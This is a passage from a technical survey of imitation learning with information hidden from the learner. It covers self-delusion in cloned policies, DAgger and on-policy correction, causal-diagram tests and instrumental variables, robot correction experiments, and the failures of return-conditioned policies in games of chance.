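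The learner's score therefore depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, not on the action it sampled. The learner also predicts each observation, and its score for that prediction depends on what occurs.

Training adjusts the network's weights using gradients, which measure how each loss would change with those weights. The program must block gradients from passing back through the sampled action. Otherwise the learner could reduce its later losses by choosing actions that make the expert easier to predict, and its probabilities would no longer match the expert's choices.

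The five-armed bandit shows why this procedure works. Suppose 1,300 runs begin with a pull of arm 3. The table shows what happens if the learner made that pull without knowing θ and if the expert made it.

| | Learner pulled arm 3 | Expert pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Runs where arm 3 is best | 260 | 780 |
| Runs where the pull gave no reward | 845 | 585 |
| Unrewarded runs where arm 3 is best | 65 (7.7%) | 195 (33.3%) |
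| Unrewarded runs where the expert would choose arm 3 next | 117 (13.8%) | 156 (26.7%) |

The percentages match those calculated earlier for the intervening agent and the conditioning agent. A learner trained on its own pulls can get the right answer without any concept of causality, because it only has to learn how often the expert chooses each arm after a given history.

The same holds for longer histories. Among training runs that produce the same actions and observations, each value of θ occurs in proportion to

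P(θ) ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ) P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ)

where π is the learner's own policy. Since π does not depend on θ, it multiplies the weight of every value of θ by the same amount and cancels out. This leaves the intervening agent's posterior. In cloning data, the expert's P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) takes the place of π, and it does not cancel because it depends on θ.

Ortega and colleagues' proof assumes that the network can represent the best prediction and that training finds it. After training, the learner no longer needs the expert. Sampling from the learner's predictions gives the same behaviour as Ortega and Braun's control rule.

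### DAgger and the need for fresh labels

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, uses nearly the same loop. Ross and colleagues begin by cloning the expert's demonstrations. They then run the learner, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, add these labels to the earlier data, and retrain on all of it. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies meets the better of the two earlier bounds, doing worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

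DAgger is meant to correct covariate shift. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a policy cloned from a person's steering did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples in each, the kart stopped falling off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only recent images and its own last six actions. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Training with DAgger put the learner in those positions, where it learned to get free.

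A learner that could already predict the expert's choices exactly would gain little from DAgger. But Ortega and colleagues point out that when a variable is hidden from the learner, it still needs fresh labels from the expert, no matter how good its model is or how much data it has. After an unrewarded pull of its own, the bandit learner needs to know how often an informed expert would choose the same arm next. The correct figure is 13.8%, but the records contain only histories in which the expert made the pull, and in those the figure is 26.7%.

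Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward Training, an older relative of DAgger, when both use the logarithmic loss. Forward Training trains a separate policy for each time step, on the situations that the policies for earlier steps lead to.

DAgger does not fully remove self-delusion, because it keeps the original demonstrations. If half the bandit runs in the dataset come from the expert and half from the learner, the expert chooses arm 3 after an unrewarded pull of that arm in 19.1% of cases. If nine tenths come from the learner, the figure is 14.8%. An engineer who suspects a hidden variable should therefore let the learner's runs dominate the data, or drop the demonstrations from the final rounds. Some versions of DAgger also let the expert control part of each run, which puts informed actions back into the history.

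### Using a simulator without further labels

ALICE, the method that Spencer and colleagues designed for their middle regime, needs a simulator and the existing demonstrations but no new answers from the expert. The program runs the learner in the simulator and estimates how much more often the learner reaches each situation s than the expert did. It then trains on the recorded examples with the weighted loss

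Σ [ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)] × loss(learner's action in s, expert's action in s)

where ρ is how often each of them reaches s. If the learner waits at green lights 20 times as often as the expert, the few recorded moments at green lights count 20 times as much. Retraining changes where the learner goes, so the program repeats the process. The extra cost is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted training error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios.

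Spencer and colleagues could not show an improvement in practice, because plain cloning already performed almost as well as the expert on their benchmarks. The weighting also does not reduce self-delusion if it depends only on what the learner can observe. The 585 unrewarded histories in the table's right-hand column all look the same to the learner, so they get the same weight, and the expert's next choice would still be arm 3 in 26.7% of them.

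Other methods compare the learner's runs with the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that the expert's runs earn and the learner's do not, trains the learner to earn it, and repeats. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a second network to tell the two sets of runs apart and rewards the learner for runs that this network classifies as the expert's.

These methods can correct self-delusion because its effects are visible in the runs. In the five-armed bandit, the expert's pulls pay out 55% of the time, while those of a learner convinced that a wrong arm is best pay out only 30% of the time. Comparing the two rates reveals the mistake even if nobody identifies the best arm. So not every on-policy method needs fresh labels, though counterfactual teaching does because it trains the learner to predict the expert's choices.

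The simulator must still include the hidden variable and vary it about as often as it varies in the real world, but the learner does not need to observe it.

### Why early errors matter less in on-policy training

A learner that starts without knowing θ will make mistakes at first. Swamy and colleagues studied whether it can still do as well as the expert in the long run, measured by the average shortfall in reward per step as the number of steps T grows without limit.

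| Type of method | Upper limit on the average shortfall |
|---|---|
| DAgger and similar methods | H × long-run error in the learner's own situations |
| GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning | Long-run difference between the learner's and the expert's rewards |
| Behaviour cloning | Sum over all steps of the error in the expert's situations and the information still missing from the history |

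H is the largest drop in performance that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, so it has the same role as u in the earlier bounds.

The difference comes from how much loss one mistake can add. For DAgger, each error adds at most H, so the total is at most H times the sum of the errors. Dividing by T to get the average makes a fixed number of early errors negligible in a long run. For cloning, the guarantee covers the worst case, in which an early error spoils all the remaining steps. That error can add as much as T, so dividing by T leaves the whole sum of errors.

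Suppose the error is 0.5 for the first ten steps and zero afterwards, in a run of 1,000 steps with H = 2. The on-policy limit is 2 × 5/1,000, or 0.01 per step. The limit for cloning is at least 5, which is uninformative because rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the shortfall per step can never exceed 2.

These are upper limits on the harm, so cloning may do much better. Swamy and colleagues used a problem in which a learner that falls off a cliff gets no reward for the rest of the run to show that early errors can do this much harm. This example does not separate the two approaches well. Nothing in it is hidden, and because even the expert could not recover from the fall, H is about as large as T, which makes the on-policy guarantee weak too. Their bandit experiments are better evidence, because a wrong pull does no lasting harm and cloning still failed in many settings.

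Two other experiments used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. In HalfCheetah, the expert knew the target, while the learner was told only whether its current speed was above or below it. In Ant, the learner was told the target only after the first 200 steps. Some learners saw only the current state, and others saw the last five states and the four actions between them.

The cloned policies were trained on 25 demonstrations. DAgger started from the same demonstrations and added nine rounds of labelled runs, with 20 runs per round for HalfCheetah and 25 for Ant. History made cloning worse on both robots. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply when it received history, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions in its own runs more accurately with history than without. When the target appeared in Ant, errors fell for every method, but most for DAgger.

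We would expect this pattern if the cloned policies were misreading their own actions. However, DAgger also received far more data, with 180 extra labelled runs in one task and 225 in the other. Both methods trained for about the same number of steps, but the experiment did not include cloning from an equally large set of expert runs. Each result averages only four training runs.

### When the hidden variable cannot be found or a mistake cannot be undone

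The guarantee of matching the expert holds only if the history eventually reveals what the learner needs to know about θ and the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with limited loss. On-policy training cannot help in the bandit with a feedback error of 50%, which fails the first condition. The second fails when a robot's first wrong action destroys the object it is handling, because learning the right action afterwards is no use for that run.

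Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an example where a better-informed expert teaches the wrong behaviour. An agent faces four doors. The first opens only with a long code, which stays the same in every run, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives 2 and the remaining two give −2, and their positions change from run to run. An expert who knows the positions always opens the door worth 2. A learner that copies this expert picks among the three doors at random and gets −2/3 on average. It would do better to learn the code, but the expert never enters it, so fresh labels from the expert would never teach it.

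In general, the learner ends up averaging the expert's actions over all the situations it can't tell apart. This can work very badly when the learner should first gather information, because an expert who already has the information never needs to look for it. Song and colleagues likewise list this as a known failure of learning from a better-informed expert.

Weihs and colleagues also describe a corridor with a goal at one end. The learner starts in the middle and can see only nearby squares, while the expert walks straight to the goal. Until the learner sees an end of the corridor, the goal is equally likely to be in either direction, so copying the expert means stepping left or right at random. If each end is ten steps away and the learner can see one square ahead, it takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal this way. Walking steadily to one end, and turning back if the goal is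 not there, takes an average of 19.

Counterfactual teaching would produce this random walk, because it correctly teaches the learner that its own steps are not evidence about the goal. A learner that mistook its first step for the expert's would keep walking in the same direction and reach an end sooner. So correcting self-delusion gives the learner the right beliefs, but not always a good strategy for acting on them.

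Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, combines imitation with reward. An auxiliary network tries to predict the expert's action from the learner's inputs. Where it succeeds, training relies mostly on imitation. Where it fails, training relies mostly on reward:

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward-based loss

The weight w is close to 1 when the auxiliary network predicts the expert's actions well and close to 0 when it does not. ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reward alone and fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks. The method needs a measurable reward and enough trials for the learner to find that reward.

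Another option is to choose an expert who knows less. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, learners did better when they copied experts whose view was closer to their own. An expert with the same view as the learner has to search for the goal, so the labels show how to search. For a driving policy, people could label situations using only the car's camera images.

Even when a task requires no searching, randomness in the environment can limit how much the expert's labels help. Song and colleagues used their simulated robots to compare DAgger with reinforcement learning from the learner's own observations. DAgger became less competitive as the random disturbance in the motors increased.

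### Corrections on recent robots

Human experts can rarely label every step of a run. Spencer and colleagues note that people find it difficult to name the right action at each moment when they are not in control and cannot see the action's effect. Robot researchers therefore often use HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when something goes wrong, and hands control back afterward. Only the person's actions become new training targets.

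*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on eight tasks, six of them on real robots. The starting policies succeeded in 25.6% of trials on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 corrected runs instead, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. Corrected runs did better than extra demonstrations on every task. The paper also compared ways of using the corrected runs in the two simulated tasks.

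| Added to the original demonstrations | Placing strawberries | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| 100 more demonstrations | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| 100 corrected runs, including the policy's own actions | 10.8% | 88.0% |
| Corrections only, all collected in one round | 89.2% | 80.0% |
| Corrections only, collected over four rounds | 92.8% | 90.0% |

Including the strawberry policy's own actions as targets nearly ruined it, probably because it learned to repeat its mistakes. Besides running the policy, then, someone or something has to identify which actions were right. Repeating the rounds helped less than using only the corrections, although it still added 10 percentage points on the fridge task.

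In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), three rounds of DAgger also raised a robot's success at folding clothes, from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) found that, for robots with many-jointed hands, corrections worked better than the same number of extra demonstrations on all four tasks where a person could take over. The fifth task, rotating a marker in the hand, did not allow takeovers.

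These gains are good evidence that training on the learner's own situations helps with covariate shift. They are weaker evidence about self-delusion, because the experiments did not vary whether the operator knew something the robot could not observe. Unlike counterfactual teaching, takeovers also add the operator's informed actions to the policy's history. If a policy that reads its history trains on the rest of the takeover, it may again learn to treat past actions as clues.

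Some inputs can still hurt a policy that learns from corrections. Guo and colleagues tested their small correcting network on a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The large model succeeded in 57.5% of trials without correction and in 95.0% with the full method. When the correcting network also received the large model's action as an input, success fell to 40.0%, even though the network learned from corrections to the robot's own runs.

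### Expert time, unsafe trials and simulator error

Corrections take a person's time even when few are needed. In Ai and colleagues' tests, human control time per run fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds, but operators still had to watch every run, and Ai and colleagues did not measure the operators' total time. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a typical workload, for tasks such as folding a box, of 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds, with retraining from scratch after each round.

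How an engineer uses that time makes a large difference. On Guo and colleagues' socket task, two hours of human work produced a 53.3% success rate with their own method and 20.0% with HG-DAgger. Their method updated its correcting network after each run in which a person took over. A method that combined demonstrations with reward-based trial and error succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

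The starting policy also has to be good enough for corrections to be useful. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) recommends waiting until the policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time before training a small network to correct it. The minimum may be lower when the whole policy is retrained. One of Ai and colleagues' policies went from a 4% success rate at preparing breakfast bowls to 96%.

A learned model may be able to replace some human corrections. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot policy trained on 25 demonstrations succeeded in 62.7% of trials over five tasks. Further training on its own runs raised this to 68.0%, and adding corrections generated with models trained on human videos raised it to 88.0%. Generated corrections should work best when the robot's observations contain everything needed to find the right action, because they cannot supply missing information that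 an informed expert would have known.

Letting a partly trained policy act can also be dangerous. DAgger's most useful data come from the learner's mistakes, but researchers cannot let a car hit a pedestrian so that an expert can label the moments before. A safety driver can take over early, but the data then contain fewer examples of recovery from serious mistakes. A simulator avoids the danger and often gives a programmed expert access to the hidden variable.

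A learner trained in a simulator can learn to misinterpret its real observations. If simulated ice makes the tyres slip more noticeably than real ice does, a car will learn to treat a few seconds without slipping as strong evidence of a dry road. It could then drive too fast on real ice, even though it no longer treats its own speed as evidence. Before relying on such training, an engineer should use real data to check how often the hidden variable takes each value and how clearly the observations reveal it.

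## Recovering information that the expert had and the learner lacks

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions during the learner's runs. Ortega and colleagues explained why recordings can't, in general, take the expert's place. Suppose a training program picks a recorded bandit run that begins with arm 1. The learner gives a probability to each arm, and the program can score these probabilities against the expert's choice. Then the learner samples its own action, say arm 3. The recording does not show what would have followed that pull, so the program cannot continue the run.

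Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 does not help either, however large the dataset, because that recording may come from a run with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues called imitation from recordings alone an open problem and concluded that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

### When a causal diagram permits imitation

One source of such assumptions is a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a diagram guarantees that a learner can match an expert whose reward nobody recorded. They call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

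For a single action X and a reward Y, the test starts by deleting all arrows that leave X. Any remaining association between X and Y comes from something that influenced both. The expert is imitable if and only if some set Z of the learner's inputs makes X and Y independent in this reduced diagram. The learner then succeeds by cloning the expert's action from Z alone, with the policy π(x | z) = P(x | z).

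Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with a driver who reacts to a car horn, H, that the learner cannot hear. The traffic in front (F), behind (B) and to the side (S) is each coded as 0 or 1 at random. The horn sounds when the three add up to an odd number. The driver acts exactly when the horn sounds, which is always right and earns a reward of 1. The diagram is

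(F, B, S) → H → X → Y, with further arrows from F, B and S to Y

A learner with cameras on all sides passes the test. It can't hear the horn, but it sees everything that makes the horn sound, so Z = {F, B, S} accounts for the whole link between the expert's action and the reward. The learner can work out when the driver would have acted, and it also earns a reward of 1. Without the side camera, the path X ← H ← S → Y stays open and no set of its inputs passes the test. The learner earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, because S is equally likely to make either action right.

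Adding an input can also make a successful imitator fail. In a simulation based on drone recordings of motorway traffic, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to imitate drivers who could see the brake lights of the car in front, which the recordings did not show. The learner could use the front car's speed and whether a car in the next lane was braking. The weather affected both that car's braking and the reward, but not the expert's action. A policy that reacted to the neighbouring car therefore made its own action depend on the weather. Its reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.2937, compared with 0.0018 for a policy that used only the front car's speed.

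If the diagram fails the test, the recorded data may still help if they include an intermediate result through which the action has all its influence on the reward. If the data also determine how each action affects that result, the learner can choose a policy that produces the result as often as the expert did. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small problem with images of handwritten digits, where it reduced the difference between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions from 0.1900 to 0.0634.

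Kumor and colleagues extended the test to several actions by working backwards from the last one, assuming at each step that the learner will take the later actions. This matters for self-delusion when, for example, the expert knows a hidden fact at its first action but the learner gets a clue to it only afterwards. The expert's second action may be predictable either from its first action or from the clue. The learner had to guess its own first action, so its second should depend only on the clue. Their algorithm finds cases like this, where a later action can make up for an earlier one that the learner could not imitate. In 10,000 randomly generated models of one such problem, cloning from the inputs the algorithm chose gave an average reward error of 0.04%, compared with 0.26% when cloning from all inputs.

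The guarantee requires the learner to match the expert in every environment that fits the diagram. The learner can't do this in the five-armed bandit, because nothing available before the first pull reveals the best arm, but it can still approach the expert's average reward over a long run. Swamy and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that a fixed fact keeps leaving evidence in the history, which lets the learner improve its estimate. The learner has no such chance when the fact changes at every step and shows only once.

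### Learning what the hidden variable does

Vuorio and colleagues use this evidence without asking the expert anything. They assume that θ stays fixed throughout each run and that the learner can act in the environment during training. Their method has three steps:

1. The learner explores, and an inference model estimates θ from each run so far. A second model uses the estimate to predict the next state. The training loss rewards accurate predictions and penalises changes in the estimate.
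2. The inference model estimates θ for each of the expert's recordings.
3. The policy learns by ordinary cloning to predict the expert's action from the current state and the estimate of θ.

The models don't need to be told what θ means. In the bandit, they only have to learn that the rewards are easier to predict given one number per run, the identity of the best arm.

The first step prevents self-delusion because the learner explores without access to θ. The inference model therefore learns to infer θ only from how the environment responds, and it approximates the intervening agent's posterior. When the policy acts, it alternates between updating the estimate of θ and choosing an action based on that estimate.

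The expert's recordings must also reveal θ through the environment's responses. In the five-armed bandit they do this well. In a recording of 100 pulls, the expert pulls the best arm about 60 times and any given rival about 10 times. Each of these 70 pulls adds on average about 0.55 nats of evidence for the best arm over that rival, so the rewards alone provide about 38 nats. A driver who slows down for ice gives much weaker evidence, because a slow car seldom slips. The inference model might be unable to tell which recordings came from icy days, and the policy would then learn an average of how the expert drives with and without ice.

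In the bandit, the trained policy closely matched the intervening agent on both the expert's runs and its own. It needed more training updates than plain cloning, as well as exploration data. Vuorio and colleagues' method also clearly beat plain cloning on the three simulated control tasks where cloning had failed, including the spacecraft task. It matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, in which a four-legged robot must find a hidden goal. The learner often starts that task in the wrong direction, and DAgger's expert can show it how to recover.

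GAIL did worse than their method, although in theory it can correct self-delusion by comparing runs. It beat plain cloning only on the spacecraft task. On the bandit task, it did not match the expert, because the expert picked arms partly at random, whereas a policy that always picks the same action in a given situation can maximise GAIL's reward.

These conditions are favourable because the expert supplied unlimited new demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues did not try to reduce the amount of data the method needs. The method also does not solve covariate shift if the demonstrations leave out situations the learner will reach.

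### Recovery without exploration

Vuorio and colleagues also proved that recordings alone can be enough under much stronger assumptions. For each recording i, one counts how often each action led to each next state, which gives an estimate p̂ᵢ of how that environment behaves. One also counts how often the expert took each action in each state, which gives an estimate π̂ᵢ of the expert's policy. When the learner acts, it weights each recording by how well that recording's environment predicts what the learner has seen:

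wᵢ ∝ ∏ₜ p̂ᵢ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

It then chooses its next action from the weighted average of the expert's policies:

π(a | history) = Σᵢ wᵢ π̂ᵢ(a | s)

The weights leave out how likely the expert was to take the learner's actions, so those actions do not count as evidence. This avoids Ortega and colleagues' problem because the learner never has to continue a recorded run. It uses each recording as a description of one environment and needs to know only how often arm 3 gave a reward in that recording, whichever arm the expert pulled first.

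By the theorem, this gives exactly the intervening agent's policy if there are infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and the expert takes every action in every state infinitely often in each one. The hidden variable must also stay fixed throughout a recording. Real demonstrations are finite, and good experts avoid many actions. If a bandit expert always pulled the best of five arms, the recording of that run would not show how the other four pay out. A careful driver's recordings seldom show what happens at high speed on ice, which the learner would need to know.

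Vuorio and colleagues outline a practical version for finite data. It fits one model to both the expert's actions and the environment's responses, then simulates exploration with the part that describes the environment. They warn that this is a harder learning problem than real exploration. The simulated runs can only be as good as the model's predictions for actions the expert rarely took.

### Noise that affects successive actions

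Sometimes the expert doesn't know about the hidden influence either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses cases like the quadcopter in a persistent wind. The recordings show the craft's actual heading, which combines the pilot's intention with the push of the wind. The same wind has already moved the craft, so it affects both the policy's input and the action the policy learns to predict. Here the learner should recover only what the pilot intended.

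The proposed remedy is an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. An instrument must be independent of the hidden noise, help predict the current input, and influence the action only through that input. The craft's earlier position can serve as an instrument because a later gust could not have affected it.

For example, let Z be the earlier position, U a gust, X the current position and Y the recorded heading. Positive numbers mean right. The pilot intends to correct half of any displacement, so the true rule is −0.5X. The gust moves the craft and changes its heading. Z and U are independent, and their four combinations are equally likely.

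| Earlier position Z | Gust U | Current position X = Z + U | Recorded heading Y = −0.5X + U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Ordinary linear cloning estimates the slope as E[XY]/E[X²], where E is the average over the four cases. This gives 0/2 = 0, so the cloned policy never corrects its course. If the gust changed the heading by 1.5U instead of U, the slope would be +0.25 and the policy would steer further off course.

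The instrument gives the correct slope:

E[ZY]/E[ZX] = −0.5/1 = −0.5

Grouping the cases by earlier position works because the gusts average out within each group. When the craft was earlier on the right, its current position averages 1 and its heading averages −0.5. When it was earlier on the left, the averages are −1 and 0.5. The difference between the groups therefore reflects only the pilot's rule.

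Real policies are rarely linear, so Swamy and colleagues developed two methods for nonlinear ones. DoubIL uses a learned model or a simulator, with fresh noise, to generate new current states from each earlier state. It then trains the policy to predict the recorded actions from these new states. ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains a second network to find earlier states for which the policy's errors do not average to zero, and trains the policy to remove those errors. Both methods compared favourably with cloning on simulated control tasks.

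Both methods assume that the noise is added to the intended action, which lets them recover the expert's rule even when the diagram fails Zhang and colleagues' test. If the noise can combine with the action in any way, the data give only upper and lower limits on the rule.

The noise must also fade, so that a sufficiently early state is independent of it. The longer the noise lasts, the earlier the instrument must be, and the less it predicts about the present. In the example, if only a tenth of the earlier position carried over, so that X = 0.1Z + U, then E[ZX] would fall to 0.1. An error of 0.02 in estimating E[ZY] would then change the estimated slope by 0.2 instead of 0.02.

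### Hidden influences of both kinds

A dataset can contain both facts that only the expert knew and noise that nobody saw. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate this with airline tickets. The people who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and special events, which the data leave out. Operating costs also move the final price, but the experts do not know them when they set the margin. In their framework, the recorded action is

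aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵉ

where π_E is the expert's policy, uₜᵒ is what only the expert sees, and uₜᵉ is noise that neither sees. The noise is independent of anything k or more steps earlier, so the history up to step t − k can serve as the instrument. The learner looks for a policy π that uses the full history hₜ and satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the next k steps from the older history, then trains the policy on the generated histories and actions. They tested it on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots with changing target speeds, using 40 demonstrations of 500 steps per task. Plain cloning scored about as badly as a random policy on the ticket task, and giving it the history did not help. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer what the expert knew. DML-IL did best on all the tasks, but its advantage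 shrank as the noise lasted longer, and on the ticket task it was little better than ResiduIL when k reached 20.

However, DML-IL does not fix self-delusion. It aims to learn the expert's average action given the history, which includes the expert's own earlier actions. Without hidden noise, cloning with history already learns exactly this. In the five-armed bandit, a perfectly trained DML-IL policy would still behave like the conditioning agent.

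The guarantee reflects this weakness. With T steps, the shortfall is at most

T²(cεν + 2δ)

where ε is the training error, ν is larger for a weaker instrument, c depends on the distribution of the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's extra information the history fails to reveal. The square of T appears here just as it does for plain cloning. In a run of 100 steps with δ = 0.01, the second term alone allows a shortfall of 2 per step.

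An engineer must also choose k, and generally cannot confirm the choice from the data. Shao and colleagues suggest statistical tests that can check a candidate instrument indirectly. They advise against using the method where noise does not simply add to the action, which is typically the case in healthcare.

### Larger tasks

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) provide the strongest evidence from longer tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, they applied Kumor and colleagues' test to simulated robots in mazes, with runs of up to 1,000 steps for a four-legged robot and 2,000 for a humanoid. The four-legged robot's learner could not see which way its body faced, and wind disturbed its compass. Hidden tremors disturbed the humanoid learner's vibration sensor. The causal diagrams showed that each policy should ignore its disturbed sensor.

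Running the test on a diagram with thousands of nodes is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues assumed that causes, including hidden ones, reach back at most k steps and work the same way throughout the run. They could then solve a short problem and apply the answer to every step. They combined the chosen inputs with cloning and two methods that learn by trial and error, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each recorded expert step and 0 for each of the learner's own. IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

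| Success rate | Expert | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The choice of inputs made the largest difference with the four-legged robot, for which the plain versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn also failed completely. But good inputs did not prevent covariate shift. In the large maze, the robot trained by causal cloning followed the expert's route at first, then drifted into places missing from the demonstrations and could not recover. Causal SQIL and IQ-Learn usually did better because they also trained on the learner's own runs, so their success is not evidence that recordings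 alone are enough. Performance in the large humanoid maze is weak evidence about any method, since the expert itself rarely succeeded there.

These tasks are much longer than a bandit game, but someone still had to supply the causal diagram. That is feasible when the inputs are a few dozen named measurements, such as joint angles and a compass reading. It is much harder when a policy acts on camera images, because a misleading cue in an image has no node in the diagram. The limit of k steps also excludes the hidden variables that cause the most persistent self-delusion. For example, the best arm of a bandit stays the same for the whole run, so its influence extends beyond any short window.

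Tagor and colleagues also found that ordinary testing can miss the problem. When the wind and tremors followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the plain versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored about as well as the causal versions, and sometimes better, because the disturbed sensors helped them predict the expert's actions. The plain versions failed when that pattern changed. An engineer with a simulator should therefore test a policy under hidden conditions that differ from those in the demonstrations, for example by reversing the usual wind direction.

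## Policies conditioned on high reward and models that predict the effects of actions

The records discussed so far came from capable experts, but many datasets also contain mediocre or random behaviour, together with the reward each run earned. A return-conditioned policy is meant to produce good behaviour from such mixed records through prediction alone. It is trained to predict the recorded action from the situation and the run's return, or total reward. When the policy acts, the engineer sets the return to a high value, and the policy samples an action typical of runs with that return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its network takes as input the earlier states and actions, along with the reward still to be earned.

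The method appeals to engineers because supervised learning tends to be more stable than reinforcement learning. But an action can accompany high rewards in the records without being a good way to get them.

### Lucky gambles in the records

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues illustrate the risk with two actions in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). One is a gamble that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. The other always gives 10. Every recorded run with a return of 100 began with the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 100 always gambles and receives 1 on average.

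Asking for 10 would solve this example, but a modest request does not always help. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a task with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble also pays 1 half the time, but loses so much the other half that it averages −2.5. The remaining gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds therefore took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. A policy asked for 1 copies these proportions, and its average reward is

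2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More records of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same proportions.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down the policy that unlimited data and a perfect network would produce:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return, and β(a | s) is how often the recorded players took action a in situation s. The formula depends on how often players took the action and how often it led to exactly the requested return, not on the action's average reward.

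Their hardest example is a two-armed bandit. Suppose that the good arm pays out 90% of the time and the bad arm 10%, and that the recorded players pulled the good arm only ten times in 100. Each arm then produced nine wins. A policy that copies the winners chooses each arm half the time and wins 50% of its games, while always choosing the good arm would win 90%. If the policy were instead conditioned on 0, the only other return in the data, it would choose the bad arm about 99% of the time.

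Unlike the expert in the box game, whose knowledge influenced its choice, the gamblers here knew nothing about the outcome. Action and luck become linked only because training groups the runs by their return, and among the runs that returned 100, every gamble paid off. Ortega and colleagues still count this as a delusion. The person requesting a return chose it, so the request carries no information about θ, which here includes how the dice will fall. But the model treats the requested return as an observed fact about the run.

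### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, with a probability of at most ε at each step that the reward or the next state differs from the usual one. At least a fraction α of the recorded runs from each starting state must have the requested return. The policy must also subtract each reward it earns from the amount still requested. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

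ε(1/α + 2)H²

If runs last ten steps, one step in 1,000 brings a surprise, and one run in ten achieves the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With one surprise in 100 steps, the bound rises to 12, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. If nothing after the starting state is random and the records contain the best achievable return, a policy conditioned on that return is optimal.

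Even in a deterministic environment, the records that return conditioning needs can be extremely rare. In one example, a good first action leads to high rewards only if the player keeps making a choice that the recorded players made one time in ten. When runs last 20 steps, at most one record in 10 billion has a return high enough to single out the good first action, and conditioning on any lower return favours the bad one. Methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each situation from the situations that follow it, need far less data because they can combine single steps from different runs. Return conditioning learns from whole runs, so in general it cannot join the good start of one run to the good end of another, even with infinite data.

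Standard benchmarks hide the problem luck causes, as Paster and colleagues point out, because simulated walking robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. Chance plays a larger part in driving and conversation. Researchers still use the method. For example, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reweighting to tasks with several objectives, with a requested return for each.

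### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues also worked out which requests a policy of this kind can reliably fulfil. Given unlimited data and a perfect network, it can do so if and only if

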